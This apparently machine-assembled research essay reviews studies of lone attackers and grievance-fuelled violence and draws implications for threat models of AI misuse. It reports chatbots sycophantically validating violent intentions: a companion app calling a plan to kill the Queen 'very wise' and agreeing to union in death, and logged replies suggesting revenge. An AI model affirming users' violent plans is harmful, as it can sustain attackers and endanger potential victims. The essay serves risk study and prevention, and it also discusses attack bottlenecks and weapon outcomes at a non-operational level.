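# What research on lone attackers implies for AI misuse threat models

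## Lone attackers, the studies of them, and threat models

Lone-actor violence is violence that one person decides on, prepares and carries out without direction from a group. The category includes some terrorists, many mass shooters and many of the people who attack public figures. Criminologists, psychologists and terrorism researchers have studied these attackers closely since about 2010, mostly by using court papers and news reports to reconstruct what each one did in the months and years before the attack.

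A general-purpose chatbot answers almost anyone, so its developer has to decide in advance which harmful users to plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malicious use as one of three broad categories of AI risk, beside malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally causing harm with a system against its developer's intent. That definition covers both an intelligence service and a man with a grudge against his former employer, and the two call for very different precautions. Research on lone attackers describes the second kind of user. Its implications for how models answer, how companies monitor accounts and when they alert the police depend on how good the evidence is and what it measures.

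### Threat models, uplift and bottlenecks

A threat model specifies who might misuse a system, for what, with what abilities, and which step the system would make easier. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a "novice actor", which it treats as equivalent to a "lone wolf", with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. It models the danger using a curve that relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the chance of success, and a distribution of how much time novices are willing to spend. Research on lone attackers bears mainly on the distribution, because it records how long real people kept going.

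Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person could achieve with other sources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the general idea schematically:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the system can do, and $X$ is everything else that matters, such as the available tools and the restrictions on use. Nobody has calibrated the function, and it allows for assistance that makes no difference or makes things worse. For a company's purposes, the fair baseline is the same person using a search engine and a library, since few people plan anything entirely unaided.

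How much uplift matters depends on which step of an attack it makes easier. It matters most at a bottleneck, a step where many attempts stop or fail. For example, a hypothetical plan with three independent steps, two with a 90 percent chance of success and one with a 10 percent chance, works about 8 percent of the time. Making one of the easy steps certain raises that to 9 percent, while raising the hard step's chance to 20 percent doubles it to 16 percent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to attack planning, arguing that AI lowers the knowledge barrier but the attacker still has to acquire materials, build what the plan needs and deploy it undetected. Whether knowledge is the bottleneck for lone attackers is an empirical question that case studies can partly answer.

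### Why researchers dropped "lone wolf"

The phrase that the safety case borrows is one that most specialists now avoid. It is closely tied to the American far right of the 1980s and 1990s, which promoted "leaderless resistance", meaning violence by individuals and small cells with no chain of command. According to Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a systematic review of 109 sources, a white supremacist propagandist introduced "lone wolfism" to promote the image of a solitary patriotic warrior. Gill (2020), in *The Data Collection Challenge*, his account of building a data set of such attackers, objects that the word suggests cunning and danger, when many of them are incompetent and depend on luck. He also worries that it sounds cool to somebody who might become one. (Real wolves, he adds, are alone only for short periods, on the way from one pack to another.)

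The term "lone" is also a problem, because attackers differ in how alone they are. Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017), in *End of the Lone Wolf*, gathered 125 cases from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, which they believe is nearly all there were. They found that these people usually hadn't chosen to be alone. Some had tried to recruit others and failed. Some had poor social skills, scorned potential comrades' level of commitment, or had drifted out of a group. The researchers therefore place attackers on a continuum from truly alone to group-based, with most nearer the middle than the popular image suggests. Borum, Fein and Vossekuil (2012), in *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism*, had already proposed rating each case on how alone the attacker was, how much direction he received and how clear his motive was.

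The term "lone actor" means that no group directs the attack, though the attacker often has social ties to others. Researchers differ on whom to include. Some count pairs, and some count people whom a group trained before they attacked alone.

### Why terrorists and mass shooters now appear in the same studies

A grievance is a person's sense that someone has wronged them. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde (2023), in *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, distinguish personal grievances, where the attacker himself was wronged, from political ones, where the victim is a group he identifies with. Grievance-fuelled violence is violence driven by a grievance, with or without an ideology.

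The older approach was to sort attackers into types, namely terrorists, school shooters, workplace attackers, violent "incels" (men who define themselves by their lack of a sexual partner and typically blame women for it), and rampage shooters, a category for those who fit none of the others. Ebbrecht and Lindekilde show how this approach can obscure a motive, using a 1994 shooting at Aarhus University in which a man killed two students. Danes remember it as the country's only school shooting. The police files, which run to more than 2,000 pages, contain several signs of an extreme misogynist worldview that people would now call incel. That category did not exist in 1994, so the public account left out the motive. The attack on a children's dance class in Southport, England, is also hard to place in the older categories. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* recounts that the British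 prime minister spoke afterwards of offenders "fixated on violence for its own sake".

Researchers studied attackers of public figures before they studied either group. Cooper, Pathé and McEwan (2022), in *The role of grievance in fatal family violence*, trace the interest in grievance to studies of people who threatened, stalked and attacked public figures, many of them over a highly personal cause. Gill took the framing of his data set from a 1999 study of American assassins, which treated an attack as the last stage of a process of thinking and action that others can often notice. Threat assessment, which is both a research field and the professional practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence and managing the risk, rests on the same premise. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, discuss dedicated threat assessment teams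 as a way of reducing lone-actor violence.

*Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) provides the best statistical support for studying these offenders together. The team pooled 68 American lone-actor terrorists with 115 solo mass murderers and used software to group the cases by similarity, without using the terrorist and mass murderer labels. Grouping them by personal background produced three clusters. About a third of each type fell into a "criminal" cluster. Nearly half of the terrorists but only a fifth of the mass murderers were "stable", with little chronic stress and few prison terms, and these proportions were roughly reversed in the "unstable" cluster. The team repeated the analysis separately for recent stresses, preparation, leakage (telling or showing a third party that one intends harm) and social connections, and every cluster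 contained both types.

The overlap is large, but there are also differences. The background clusters were only moderately distinct, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Some of the similarity comes from how researchers classify cases. Cooper and colleagues, for example, assumed a grievance in ten school killings where the record gave too little detail, because similar killings had one. A grievance also doesn't explain an attack by itself, since, as Ebbrecht and Lindekilde point out, humiliation is much more common than this kind of violence.

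The stable cluster is also a problem for any threat model that assumes lone attackers are novices, because about 29 percent of the people in it had served in the military.

### How the case studies are made

Much of what follows draws on two studies. The first, *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. The United States Department of Homeland Security funded the project in 2011. The team compiled a list of names from earlier research, terrorism databases and news archives. They wrote a codebook of more than 180 questions about each person's upbringing, criminal record, contacts, preparations and attack, and student coders searched public documents for the answers. Three coders worked on each case separately. Where they disagreed, the team went by the quality of the source, ranking court records highest and personal opinion blogs lowest.

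To get enough cases, the team broadened its definition to include pairs who acted without a wider group and people who attacked alone after a terrorist group had trained and equipped them. It excluded people who had plotted with police informants and believed they belonged to a cell.

Gill, Horgan and Deckert's main negative finding was that the 119 lone-actor terrorists they studied had no uniform profile, and later work has not overturned it. In the literature that Kenyon and colleagues reviewed, lone-actor terrorists tended to be male and under 50, but so are most other criminals. Gill, Horgan and Deckert found more consistent patterns in how the attackers behaved. The attacks were rarely sudden, and other people generally knew something beforehand.

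Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied fewer cases in more depth. They ranked Gill's 119 cases by how much was known about the planning phase, kept the 43 best documented and added 12 more, eight of them Dutch. They excluded attackers who worked in pairs and expanded the codebook to 198 variables, all tied to motivation, capability or timing. For five of the Dutch cases, they had police files and interviews with investigators and prosecutors. Because nearly four fifths of their sample comes from the earlier study, agreement between the two should not count as independent replication.

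### What the samples leave out

Both studies describe known attackers and plotters, with no comparison group of similar people who did nothing. A trait that half of attackers share may be just as common among their neighbours. Later studies have begun to add comparison groups. *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the general public on many of the same items, and Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, compared 45 lone actors with 58 terrorists who acted in groups. Their lone actors had less criminal history than the group members, whereas several earlier studies had found the opposite, so findings about who lone attackers are vary from sample to sample.

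Missing data is a harder problem. Journalists seldom report what an attacker did not do, and Gill could establish a definite "no" for fewer than 5 percent of answers. His team counted every answer that was not a "yes" as a "no", which lowers most percentages, but press interest in mental illness raises the percentage for it. A separate European project with similar variables and a different definition found that 28 percent of its lone actors were socially isolated, compared with 52.9 percent in Gill's study, and he could not fully explain the gap. A later project with the Greater Manchester Police offers some reassurance, because closed files gave broadly similar results to public ones.

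Schuurman and colleagues handled gaps better, because they reported the share of cases with missing information for each variable. On the point closest to AI, they confirmed that 11 percent of their sample had used the internet to research possible targets, but they had no information on another 44 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 11 to 55 percent. One researcher did all the coding, and no one formally tested whether a second would have reached the same answers. They also chose the best-documented cases, which probably tilts the sample towards people who talked or left traces.

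The cases are Western, partly because the researchers lacked the sources and language skills to study others. The attacks in the 2018 study date from 2015 or earlier, most of them from before 2011. All of these people acted before general-purpose chatbots existed, so their histories can show which steps were hard, but not how someone with an AI assistant would have handled them.

For a threat model, the most important gap in these studies is the missing data on foiled and abandoned plans. Police sometimes disrupt a plot without a conviction or publicity, and a person who gives up after a month leaves no court record. The studies therefore undercount people whom an obstacle stopped. They are likely to underestimate how many people a bottleneck stops, and the number who might get past it with extra help is unknown.

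### Motivation and perceived capability

Schuurman and colleagues built their codebook around a framework from criminology in which an attack requires both motivation and a perceived capability to carry it out successfully. They define motivation as goal-directed attention to planning, preparing and committing the violence. They treat it as a product of a person's situation, so it can fade as the situation changes, and what sustains it may differ from what first caused it. Perceived capability includes weapons and skill, but also the ability to overcome one's own moral resistance to killing, which the researchers suspect is harder to do alone than in a group.

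A motivated person looks for the means to attack, and a person who believes an attack is feasible finds it easier to stay motivated. The researchers argue that most people cannot stay motivated without that belief. Interrupting either process should therefore stop the attack. The framework also provides a first defence against false alarms, because far more people make threats than take any step towards being able to carry them out.

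This theory guided the data collection, but the data do not test it. On average, attackers began gathering the means for an attack before they settled on a target, which led the researchers to wonder whether some people adjust their intentions to what they can already do. Clemmow and colleagues found that attackers with more social connections prepared differently, and suggested that contact with others had raised their real or perceived capability. The association was modest (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

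*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* distinguishes the rate at which people attempt attacks from the rate at which attempts succeed. If the framework is right, AI assistance could affect either rate, and a company would have to measure the two effects separately. A model that gives correct and useful help could raise both rates. A model that gives poor help in a confident tone might raise only the first, by persuading someone who would otherwise have given up that he can go through with it. A test that measures only whether novices complete a task better with a model than without one would miss that effect.

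## How a grievance becomes an intention to attack

Researchers who reconstruct lone attackers' histories tend to find a similar sequence. The attacker feels wronged, blames a person or group for it, and comes to believe that violence against that target is justified. Something then prompts the attacker to decide on an attack, and he or she has to hold to that decision, often for months, until carrying it out. The sequence is a way of organising case histories, and real cases skip steps or follow a different order. It is useful for a threat model because a chatbot could make one step more likely and another less likely, even within the same conversation.

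### From a perceived wrong to a decision

A grievance can rest on an imagined wrong. Cooper and colleagues counted a killing as grievance-fuelled even where the grievance came from mental illness, because the killer still perceived an injustice. They also cite research suggesting that a personal crisis often precedes the grievance and draws the person towards it, which would make ideology less of a cause than it appears. Who is at risk then depends partly on whom the person blames, which can include people close to them. In 20 of the 38 family killings that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, the killer acted on a grievance, and six of those 20 killers also killed someone outside the family.

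Believing that violence is legitimate is different from being motivated to commit it. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022) point out in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* that a significant minority of people accept terrorist violence as legitimate, but only a small proportion of them ever take part in it. Schuurman and colleagues argue that preventing the belief and disrupting the motivation take very different kinds of intervention. For example, arguing against someone's ideology addresses the belief, while help with work or housing after a crisis might leave the belief unchanged but remove the pressure to act on it.

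The gap between a grievance and an intention to attack may explain why planning often starts after a particular event. Schuurman and colleagues could identify a clear trigger in 44 percent of their 55 cases. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) describes two mechanisms that often appear among impulsive attackers. One is "unfreezing", where a bereavement, a divorce or a release from prison cuts someone off from his routines and relationships and leaves him with less to lose. The other is an encouragement cue, such as a public call for attacks or an attack by somebody he identifies with. Both seem to have contributed to the 2015 attack in Copenhagen. The attacker had left prison with few social ties and had asked social services for help finding a job but did not get it. He killed two people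 shortly after a high-profile attack by others.

But triggers are easy to find in hindsight, and without a comparison group, the 44 percent figure doesn't measure how much these events raise the risk.

The decision to attack also has to last, because motivation can fade. On average, the attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied formed the intention well before they chose a target, so they had time to lose interest or change their minds. Extremist material and admired attackers can keep someone committed during that time by presenting violence as acceptable and effective and by weakening his resistance to killing.

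### How alone lone actors are

Schuurman and colleagues also recorded how much contact and encouragement each person had. The last column below shows the results if every case with missing information were a "yes".

| Finding in the 55 cases | Confirmed | No information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside encouragement or justification for violence | 78% | 9% | 87% |
| Contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists | 62% | 9% | 71% |
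| Trigger event before planning | 44% | 22% | 66% |
| Social contact with leaders or authority figures in such groups | 33% | 16% | 49% |
| Recognised member of such a group at some point | 31% | 4% | 35% |

Only two of the 55 lone actors acted under outside pressure or guidance, but 78 percent had first found approval for violence from someone else. They were therefore alone mainly in making the final decision. The approval did not have to come from anyone they knew, and some had only read or watched extremist material.

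Lindekilde and colleagues describe two broad relationships between lone actors and radical circles, based on earlier work that traced 25 well-documented cases. "Peripheral" attackers adopted a movement's ideas and its arguments for violence but never became full members, sometimes because others found them too erratic to trust. "Embedded" attackers had belonged to a group or movement and had either drifted away or stayed while pursuing their own plans.

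These figures come from terrorists, so they may not hold for a workplace or school attacker with no cause.

### Mental disorder, suicide and fame

Sarma and colleagues tested whether mental health difficulties, a common explanation for lone attacks, raise the risk of terrorism more generally. They reviewed 56 papers covering 73 samples and 13,648 people. In the 18 samples that reported diagnoses, 17.4 percent of terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives (95 percent confidence interval 11.1 to 26.3), compared with the researchers' benchmark of 29 percent for the general population. Ten studies looked at difficulties that appeared before the person became involved in terrorism or came to the authorities' attention. The pooled rate in those studies was 27.8 percent, which includes psychological problems as well as diagnosed disorders.

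The results don't support the idea that terrorists in general are unusually likely to be mentally ill, but the evidence is weak. Sarma and colleagues rated every study at high risk of bias. Many relied on press and court reports, which can omit a diagnosis that nobody thought relevant. Rates may also be higher among lone actors than among other terrorists. In one European sample that they cite, 37 percent of lone actors showed some indication of mental illness and 25 percent had a diagnosis. The 25 percent figure is higher than the average for terrorists but no higher than the population benchmark.

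A mental disorder can matter in an individual case without explaining the attack, since most people with the same diagnosis never attack anyone. Schuurman and colleagues found that at least 60 percent of the attackers they studied considered practical or personal constraints when choosing a target, and they concluded that mental health problems do not rule out basic planning or weighing drawbacks. A company that expected dangerous users to sound confused would miss many of them.

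Suicidality bears more directly on the decision to attack, because a person who expects to die has less reason to fear the consequences. Among the 53 lone-actor homicides with data in Cooper and colleagues' review, 54.7 percent of killers took their own lives at the scene, compared with 15.8 percent in grievance-fuelled family killings. Most of the lone-actor cases were school killings, so the figure shouldn't be applied to lone terrorists. Still, it means that some people moving towards an attack may first appear to be at risk of suicide.

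The wish for fame is harder to measure. Schuurman and colleagues mention a desire for infamy among the things that bring attackers to other people's notice. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) discusses a growing category, nihilistic violent extremism, in which people pursue destruction and notoriety without a coherent political cause. The prospect of an audience may give these people much of the motivation that others get from an ideology.

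### A chatbot as confidant: the Windsor Castle case

A person who wanted approval for an attack once had to get it from other people, or from something they had written or recorded. Confiding in people was risky because they might argue, get scared or call the police. A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, is available at any hour and accepts people whom an extremist group would reject as unreliable. It may approve of an attack, or it may calm the user, contradict him or direct him to help. The chatbot in the Windsor Castle case responded in both ways, with approval at some points and discouragement at others.

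On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested a 19-year-old man with a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he had come to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes the months before the arrest in enough detail to show where the chatbot fits in the sequence of events.

The man's grievance was the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018, and he told a psychiatrist that he formed the plan in early 2021 to avenge the massacre and give his life a purpose. At about that time he applied unsuccessfully for military and police posts, partly to get closer to the royal family. He was also isolated after his twin sister left for university and his grandmother died. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December. He therefore had the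 grievance, the plan and the weapon before he started using the chatbot, and he had used it for only about three weeks when he reached the castle.

He lied to almost everyone else in those weeks but told the chatbot that he was an assassin. When he named the Queen as his intended victim, it replied "that's very wise" and expressed confidence that he could do it, according to the prosecution's account in The Journal, an Irish news site. It later reassured him about acting earlier than planned. But on 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. On 24 December it said it would never let him die, but then agreed that the two of them would be united in death. He told a psychiatrist that this reunion was "quite a big motivating factor", so the chatbot may have strengthened his intention by making death attractive, apart from anything it wrote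 about the Queen.

The app may also have helped to stop him. In a police interview two months later, he said he had given himself up because he remembered the message that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, although the evidence is the man's own account.

Three psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic. One who considered him psychotic believed that loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The one who did not still suspected that its supportive replies had reinforced his intentions. He also described being encouraged by imagined companions, some dating from childhood. Hilliard found that he was psychotic by the time of the offence, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill and still bore significant responsibility. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years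 in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

He had also written in his journal about a "need for being known", and on the morning of his arrest he sent a video to about thirty people and asked them to pass it to the news. The case combines a political grievance, personal failure, suicidality, psychosis and a wish for fame, and nobody can say how it would have ended without the app.

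### What happens when chatbots agree

Experiments can isolate the effect of approval better than a single case can. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it affirms what users think or do, whether or not the approval is deserved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants. In one, about 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Compared with those who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one rated their own conduct as more right, by 1.04 points on the study's scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. In the other study, which used hypothetical conflicts, the effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

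These were ordinary quarrels, and the study measured intentions immediately afterwards. Still, the participants became surer that they were right, which is a mild version of the early steps from grievance to justification. Agreement from a chatbot might also increase isolation over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing agreeing chatbots with neutral ones and, in two of its studies, with challenging ones.

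*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can make even a user who updates his beliefs perfectly on the evidence nearly certain of something false. Its agreement looks to him like independent confirmation, although the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway. The paper reports that a support organisation, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of such delusional spiraling.

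*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users whom a chatbot had harmed psychologically, by their own account or their family's. The researchers confirmed by hand that 82 of the users' messages expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot validated the feelings behind these messages in 59.6 percent of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent. How often it encouraged violence is unclear, because the paper gives a third in one place and 17 percent in another. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

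The sample consists of people whose conversations had already gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots respond like this in general. Most of the messages also came from exchanges with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs and having each model write the next reply. Delusion-linked behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, appeared at a rate of 86.2 percent in the original replies, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and about 70 percent for a version of Grok 4.20. Part of the improvement arises because the team looked for excerpts with bad replies. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3 percent.

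The models differed even more in how often they discouraged harm to the user or to others. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2 percent of replies and a small Qwen model in 5.0 percent, compared with 25.0 percent in the original conversations. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the history grew. This is especially concerning with lone attackers, because someone who returns to the same grievance for months will build up a very long history.

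### What happens when chatbots contradict

The same technology can also weaken beliefs that support a grievance. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a chatbot argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 participants, average belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated.

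The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. A single tailored message produced most of the effect. But when they instructed the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Evidence therefore mattered far more than rapport. This is encouraging for grievances that rest on a false public claim, but evidence may help less with a private grievance against an employer or a former partner, where the chatbot has few independent facts to offer.

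Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments with people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 participants) or the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 participants), within days of each event. Talking to the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, even though few facts about the first attack had emerged. In the Kirk experiment, it had no effect on support for political violence. Support was already near the bottom of the scale in the control group, so it had little room to fall, and the result doesn't show how the chatbot would affect someone who favours violence. Still, the result is consistent with the distinction between belief and motivation, and a company shouldn't assume that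 correcting a user's facts has removed his wish to attack.

### Whether companion chatbots lead to violence

Allen argues that there is no reason to believe in a general link between companion chatbots and violence, and suggests the comparison with violent video games may hold. Thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on murderers, and he thinks many do so out of curiosity or an interest in true crime. He makes an exception for the rare user with severe mental health vulnerabilities. Films and novels have occasionally become part of such a person's delusions too, but a chatbot adapts to the person and can affirm whatever they tell it. Allen therefore expects cases to remain very rare but become more common as more people use chatbots.

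The evidence fits that view, though it doesn't rule out a small general effect. None of the experiments measured violence, and attacks are too rare for an experiment of ordinary size to detect a change. In the Windsor case, the chatbot most plausibly sustained an intention that already existed, and at that same stage its replies may also have helped to end it. A better test would compare the conversations of users who went on to attack with those of similarly aggrieved users who did not, but AI companies would have to give researchers access to the logs.

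## What lone attackers manage to do, and where their plans fail

A person who has decided on an attack still has to obtain a weapon, learn to use it, choose a target and reach it before anyone stops him. Most of the 55 lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied planned their attack to some degree, but the researchers could confirm training, outside help or secrecy for only a minority. The last column below again shows the result of counting every case with missing information as a "yes".

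| Finding in the 55 cases | Confirmed | No information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least rudimentary planning | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Chose firearms | 62% | 2% | 64% |
| Tried to build explosives | 44% | 4% | 48% |
| Took firearms training | 35% | 29% | 64% |
| Practised shooting by themselves | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| Had help with preparation | 29% | 7% | 36% |
| Took precautions to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% | 44% |
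| Had help with planning | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| Had military or paramilitary training | 15% | 7% | 22% |

Only 11 percent of the attackers acted spontaneously, although Gill suggests in a synthesis of the field that sudden attacks may be becoming less rare.

Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited skill with weapons may explain why lone attacks kill fewer people than group attacks. The training figures are too incomplete to settle this, because nearly a third of cases had no information on firearms training and not everyone in the sample wanted a gun. If all those who trained were among the 62 percent who chose firearms, more than half of them had some training.

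The lack of secrecy surprised the researchers most. Someone who expects to die might see no reason to hide evidence, although the researchers point out that discovery before the attack would defeat his plan too. Secrecy would therefore have helped these people, but they may not have realized it. The researchers also mention inexperience and carelessness, either of which would lead someone to take few precautions.

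### Firearms and explosives

The type of weapon greatly affects how many people die. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Analysis Paper*, compiled a database of 120 perpetrators in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014, counting pairs and trios as well as individuals. The perpetrators launched 72 attacks and killed 195 people. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Attack Methodology and Logistics*, found that attackers with firearms carried out about a third of these attacks and caused almost 90 percent of the deaths. Explosives featured in 31.6 percent of plots but caused only 4 percent of deaths. All eight of those deaths came from one bombing, in Oslo in 2011.

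Palombi and Gomis attribute the gap to explosives requiring much more technical knowledge than firearms, and often outside support. Access also matters, since attackers in the 55 cases had obtained only 47 percent of the firearms specifically for an attack. Some attackers already had guns because they hunted or shot for sport, had used them in other crimes, or were fascinated by them, so getting a weapon was not an obstacle for them.

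American plots have shifted towards simpler methods. In *The Mobilization Puzzle* (2023), Jensen, Doody and colleagues at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, analysed 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. The share of plots involving explosives fell from nearly half in the 2000s to 31.5 percent in the 2010s, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled and became a majority. An attacker who chooses a simple method has less use for technical advice, whether from a manual, an accomplice or a chatbot.

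### How plots end

Success rates vary widely between studies, largely because researchers in each study could find different kinds of plots. Of the 55 lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues, 74 percent (about 41 people) carried out an attack, and the rest were arrested first. In 13 percent of cases, the attack failed during execution. That is about seven people if the percentage refers to the whole sample, or five if it refers only to those who attacked. The researchers chose the best-documented cases, and attacks usually produce more documents than arrests, so the 74 percent is probably too high for lone plots in general.

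*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used professional risk assessments of 143 people convicted of extremist offences. In this sample, 30 percent of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 40 percent of those in pairs and 41 percent of those in groups (Jacques, 2024, *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*). Police and security services stopped most plots of all three kinds. The sample included only 44 lone attackers, so the gap between them and the groups could easily be due to chance. Because it included only convicted people, it also left out attackers who died, many of whom will have completed their plan.

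The American data provide the most detailed breakdown of outcomes. Jensen and colleagues count a plot as foiled if police stopped it before the perpetrators attempted it, and as failed if the perpetrators attempted it but made an error or their weapon did not work. A mass-casualty plot is one intended to kill or injure at least four people. The table includes plots by groups as well as individuals, and the plots in the last column are also counted in the column before it.

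| Type of plot | Foiled | Failed | Attack carried out | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Low-casualty violence | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Mass-casualty violence | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |

Fewer than one in ten mass-casualty plots caused the four casualties that would make them a success on their own terms.

It is unclear whether acting alone makes a plot more or less likely to succeed. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots since 1993 and attributes only 14 percent to true lone attackers. Of the people it counts as definite or possible lone attackers, 63.2 percent had at least some success, a higher rate than teams had. But the group is very small (the percentage probably represents 12 of 19 cases), and the definition raises its success rate by excluding anyone who met a person he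 took for a fellow believer. In many foiled plots, that person was an informant or undercover officer. In Jensen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for informants separately, acting alone had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial advantage for lone attackers or a slight disadvantage.

### Where plans stop

Many more plots fail because they are discovered than because the plotters make mistakes. START found that the authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the 121 jihadist plots. Sixteen involved a failure by the plotters themselves, such as a mechanical mistake or a change of mind, and only six failed entirely for that reason. In Jensen and colleagues' data, police learned of a third of the foiled mass-casualty plots from community members' tips and another quarter from informants or undercover agents.

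These figures understate how many plotters were incompetent, because police often intervene before a plotter's abilities are tested. The authorities knew about 61 of START's plots by the time the plotters were communicating their intentions. They let 12 of these continue to the final stage, usually with undercover officers supplying weapons that could not work. Nobody knows how many of these plotters would have found a real weapon without the officers. Of the American mass-casualty plots that police did not foil, about 23 percent failed in the attempt. The failure rate might have been higher among the foiled plots, since careless plotters are probably easier to catch.

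Incompetence can also lead to discovery. Ellis and colleagues found that chance played a part in the discovery of 40 percent of right-wing perpetrators, excluding those whom police identified during or just after an attack. Some were discovered during an investigation into another offence, and others set off a device by accident. A study could reasonably count such an accident as either a discovery or a technical failure, so the share it reports for each depends partly on that choice.

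Failure to obtain a weapon is easier to identify. Jensen and colleagues examined 1,532 records of people involved in violent plots, and in 14 percent of them the person never acquired the weapon the plan required. The odds of success were about ten times as high for people who did acquire it, although the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.6 to 38. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks, because part of the association follows from the definitions. The study counted a plot as successful if the perpetrators used a weapon, and using one generally requires having one. Some plotters would also have acquired a weapon later if police had not arrested them first.

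Device failures are common in the case histories, though none of these studies gives a separate percentage for them. In Stockholm, a man killed only himself when one of his devices went off. In Milan, a man who tried to bomb a barracks lost a hand, a forearm and an eye when only part of his device exploded. HSToday's *ISIS-Inspired IED Attack at Gracie Mansion* describes a more recent case in New York, where two teenagers attacked with several home-made devices, none of which detonated. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the odds of success were 82 percent lower for bombings and assassinations than for other violent plots.

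Many attackers who use a weapon cause less harm than they intended. The difference between the last two columns of the American table roughly measures how often this happens. Nearly 19 percent of mass-casualty plots led to an attack that caused fewer than four casualties, about twice the share that caused four or more. Poor execution explains some of these cases, but luck or a quick response by police or bystanders may explain others.

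Giving up is the hardest kind of failure to count, because abandoned plans seldom leave a public record and START groups changes of mind with mechanical mistakes. The closest thing to a count is a control group in the American data, which made up 10 percent of the 1,313 people analysed. People in this group were charged with making threats but had picked no specific target and taken no real steps towards an attack. They may have lost interest, found the task too hard or never meant what they wrote. The true number of people who get no further than this is probably far larger, because the data include only those who threatened someone openly enough to be prosecuted.

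### Written instructions and practised skill

Many plotters fail despite having instructions. Michael Kenney, a terrorism researcher, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. He uses the Greek word *techne* for technical knowledge that a manual or teacher can set out in explicit steps, and *métis* for practical skill that a person develops only by doing the task. A surgeon, for example, cannot learn to operate from a textbook alone. Kenney spent five months interviewing militants and officials in Britain and Spain, and he makes this argument in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

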